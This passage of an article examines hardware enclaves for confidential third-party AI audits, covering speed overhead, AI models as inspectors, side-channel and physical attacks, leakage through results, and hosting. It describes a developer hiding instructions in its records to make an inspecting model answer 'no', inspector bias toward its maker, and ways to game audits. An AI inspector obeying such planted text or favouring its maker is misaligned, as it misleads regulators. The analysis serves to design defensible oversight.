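Sending instructions separately caused nearly all of the extra overhead, even when the tool wasn't used. It made the model take about 3.6 times as long to run even without encryption. An auditor collecting activations from this model would therefore wait nearly five times as long as for an ordinary run (2.168 seconds against 0.445), not 38% longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending separate instructions only for the layers being examined, which would recover some of the lost speed.

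The overhead may be higher on newer chips. Phala, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, measured losses on Nvidia's B300 of 13–22% for ordinary language models and up to 25% for models that use only some of their weights for each token. Phala explains that newer GPUs calculate faster but the encrypted connection hasn't kept up. For example, if a calculation takes 90 milliseconds and encryption adds 9, the overhead is 10%. If a new chip halves the calculation time and encryption still adds 9, the overhead is 20%.

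These slowdowns are small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave audit. The tools that give auditors a model's internal signals need more work. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a design like Pour Demain's, considers the underlying enclaves ready for use but says that these tools still need to be built and tested.

### Using an AI model as the inspector

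Some audits require judgement that is hard to write into a program. A regulator might want to know whether training data contains instructions, however worded, for making a weapon, or whether a developer's internal records contradict its public safety claims. Human inspectors could answer these questions but would remember the secrets they read.

Instead, the two sides could have an AI model inspect the developer's records inside the enclave. They would agree on the model, its instructions and the form of its answer, which could be a single yes or no. The developer would send the records to the enclave, which would release the model's answer and delete everything else. Apollo Research's proposal for inspecting training data also uses an AI grader, but the developer runs that grader and could change its scores, which an enclave would prevent.

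The enclave can enforce the one-word answer with a simple program, so a single run reveals at most one bit of information, even if the inspecting model misbehaves. But the bits add up over repeated runs, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a whole number between one and a million, such as the width of a hidden layer. The developer should therefore be able to review each question and limit how many the regulator asks.

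This arrangement moves much of the trust from human inspectors to the inspecting model. Attestation shows that the agreed model ran, but not that its judgement was right. Suppose the model reads a million documents and flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones. It will flag about 1,000 documents even if the collection contains nothing dangerous, so the presence of flags would be almost no evidence of danger. The regulator could measure the error rate by planting documents whose correct classification it knows, then set a threshold above the expected number of false alarms. But a threshold that high would miss a collection with ten dangerous documents.

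The developer also needs a way to appeal. If the model misidentifies an internal product name as a pathogen's, the developer could submit an explanation to the enclave and have the model reassess the name. Both sides would need to agree on the rules for appeals beforehand, or the developer could keep submitting explanations until one worked.

A malicious developer might hide an instruction in its records for the inspecting model to answer "no". The model probably has to be public so that both sides can examine it, and this increases the danger because the developer can practise on its own copy. Choosing the inspecting model at random from several would help. If the hidden text works on two of five models, it has a 40% chance of succeeding, although text that works on one model may well work on the others.

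The inspecting model might also be biased towards the company that made it. METR's investigators at OpenAI faced a similar problem when they used an OpenAI model to analyse an incident that the same model had taken part in. A regulator should choose a model from a company with no stake in the result. For now, an AI inspector seems better suited to flagging records that need a closer look than to deciding whether a model may go on sale.

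### Attacks on the hardware

Everything above depends on the chip's secrets being impossible to extract. Someone who extracted its signing key could produce a valid report for software that never ran. The regulator could then no longer be sure which model it had tested or that its questions had stayed secret.

An operator with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat an enclave without the manufacturer's help, by exploiting a weakness that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks of several kinds, including memory aliasing, in which the attacker makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory. Trask and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that an enclave is nearly as good as not having to trust anyone because the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it.

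Other attacks, called side channels, use information that the enclave gives off as it works, such as timing. A developer that hosts the enclave could time the weapons test to estimate how many requests its model had refused, much as it could from the length of encrypted answers. Making every answer take the same time would prevent this but waste computing power. Large models are more exposed to such attacks because they run on many GPUs. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model.

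ANSSI considers enclaves a useful additional defence but not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. This matters for audits because a malicious developer that hosts the enclave is such an administrator.

Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses with new firmware, and a regulator can refuse reports from chips running older versions. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on hardware from different manufacturers, so that a cheat would have to break all of it to falsify the result. But each machine would hold a copy of the weights and questions, so breaking any one of them could leak these secrets. If each of three kinds of chip independently had a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three were broken would be about 0.01%, while the chance that at least one was broken would be 14%.

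Secrets can also leak from software outside the enclave. In a recent test described by Miller, a researcher put fake secrets in prompts to AI companies and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to these companies, then disconnected three of the companies, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. The enclaves themselves may not have failed, since a prompt may pass through other software before it reaches them.

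### What the results give away

Even perfect hardware releases whatever the agreed program outputs. A malicious regulator could write a program that hides pieces of the weights in its results, and a malicious developer could hide the regulator's questions in any results sent to the developer. Both sides therefore have to review the program, and the safest program releases very little.

Pass-or-fail verdicts on 1,000 weapons requests fit into 125 bytes, far too little data to steal a model. Activations are much larger. If a layer produces 6,000 activations per token, stored in two bytes each, exporting that layer's activations for 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would release 2.4 gigabytes. The regulator could instead run its lie detector or other analysis inside the enclave and export only the scores. It would then have less freedom to follow up on surprises, and being able to do so is one of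 the main reasons for wanting activations.

### Who controls the building

Whoever hosts the machine has the best opportunity to attack it. The regulator's test questions are at greater risk if the developer hosts it, and the developer's weights are at greater risk if the regulator does. A cloud company independent of both would be a better host than Google's cloud was for testing Gemini, which is Google's own model, but both sides would have to trust the company's staff.

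The host can also switch the enclave off. A developer that guessed from the audit's timing that its model was failing could cut the power and blame a fault. It could also run the audit repeatedly and report only the best score. A public log of every audit started, including unfinished ones, would expose both tactics, and a regulator could treat repeated interruptions as a failure.

Inspectors can make physical attacks harder by examining and sealing the machines. According to ANSSI, an attestation can include the chip's unique identifier. A regulator could therefore accept reports only from machines its inspectors had sealed. The inspectors would then need to return to check the seals, or keep someone on site.

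Purpose-built hardware might need less guarding. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors how the chip is used. Both sides could then be confident that only the final result of an evaluation would leave the device. But someone would have to design and manufacture these devices, test the enclosures against skilled attackers, and persuade developers to install them.

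*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes relying more on guards and less on chips. Confidential data would never leave a monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Powerful but untrusted machines would repeat the developer's computations, while very simple devices would handle the steps that security depends on. Neither side would need to trust the other's chips, and most of the system could run on existing hardware. Guards and inspectors would have to control access to the building and check that every device was correctly wired and installed. That is a lot of effort to audit a lending model, but it may be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a weapon.
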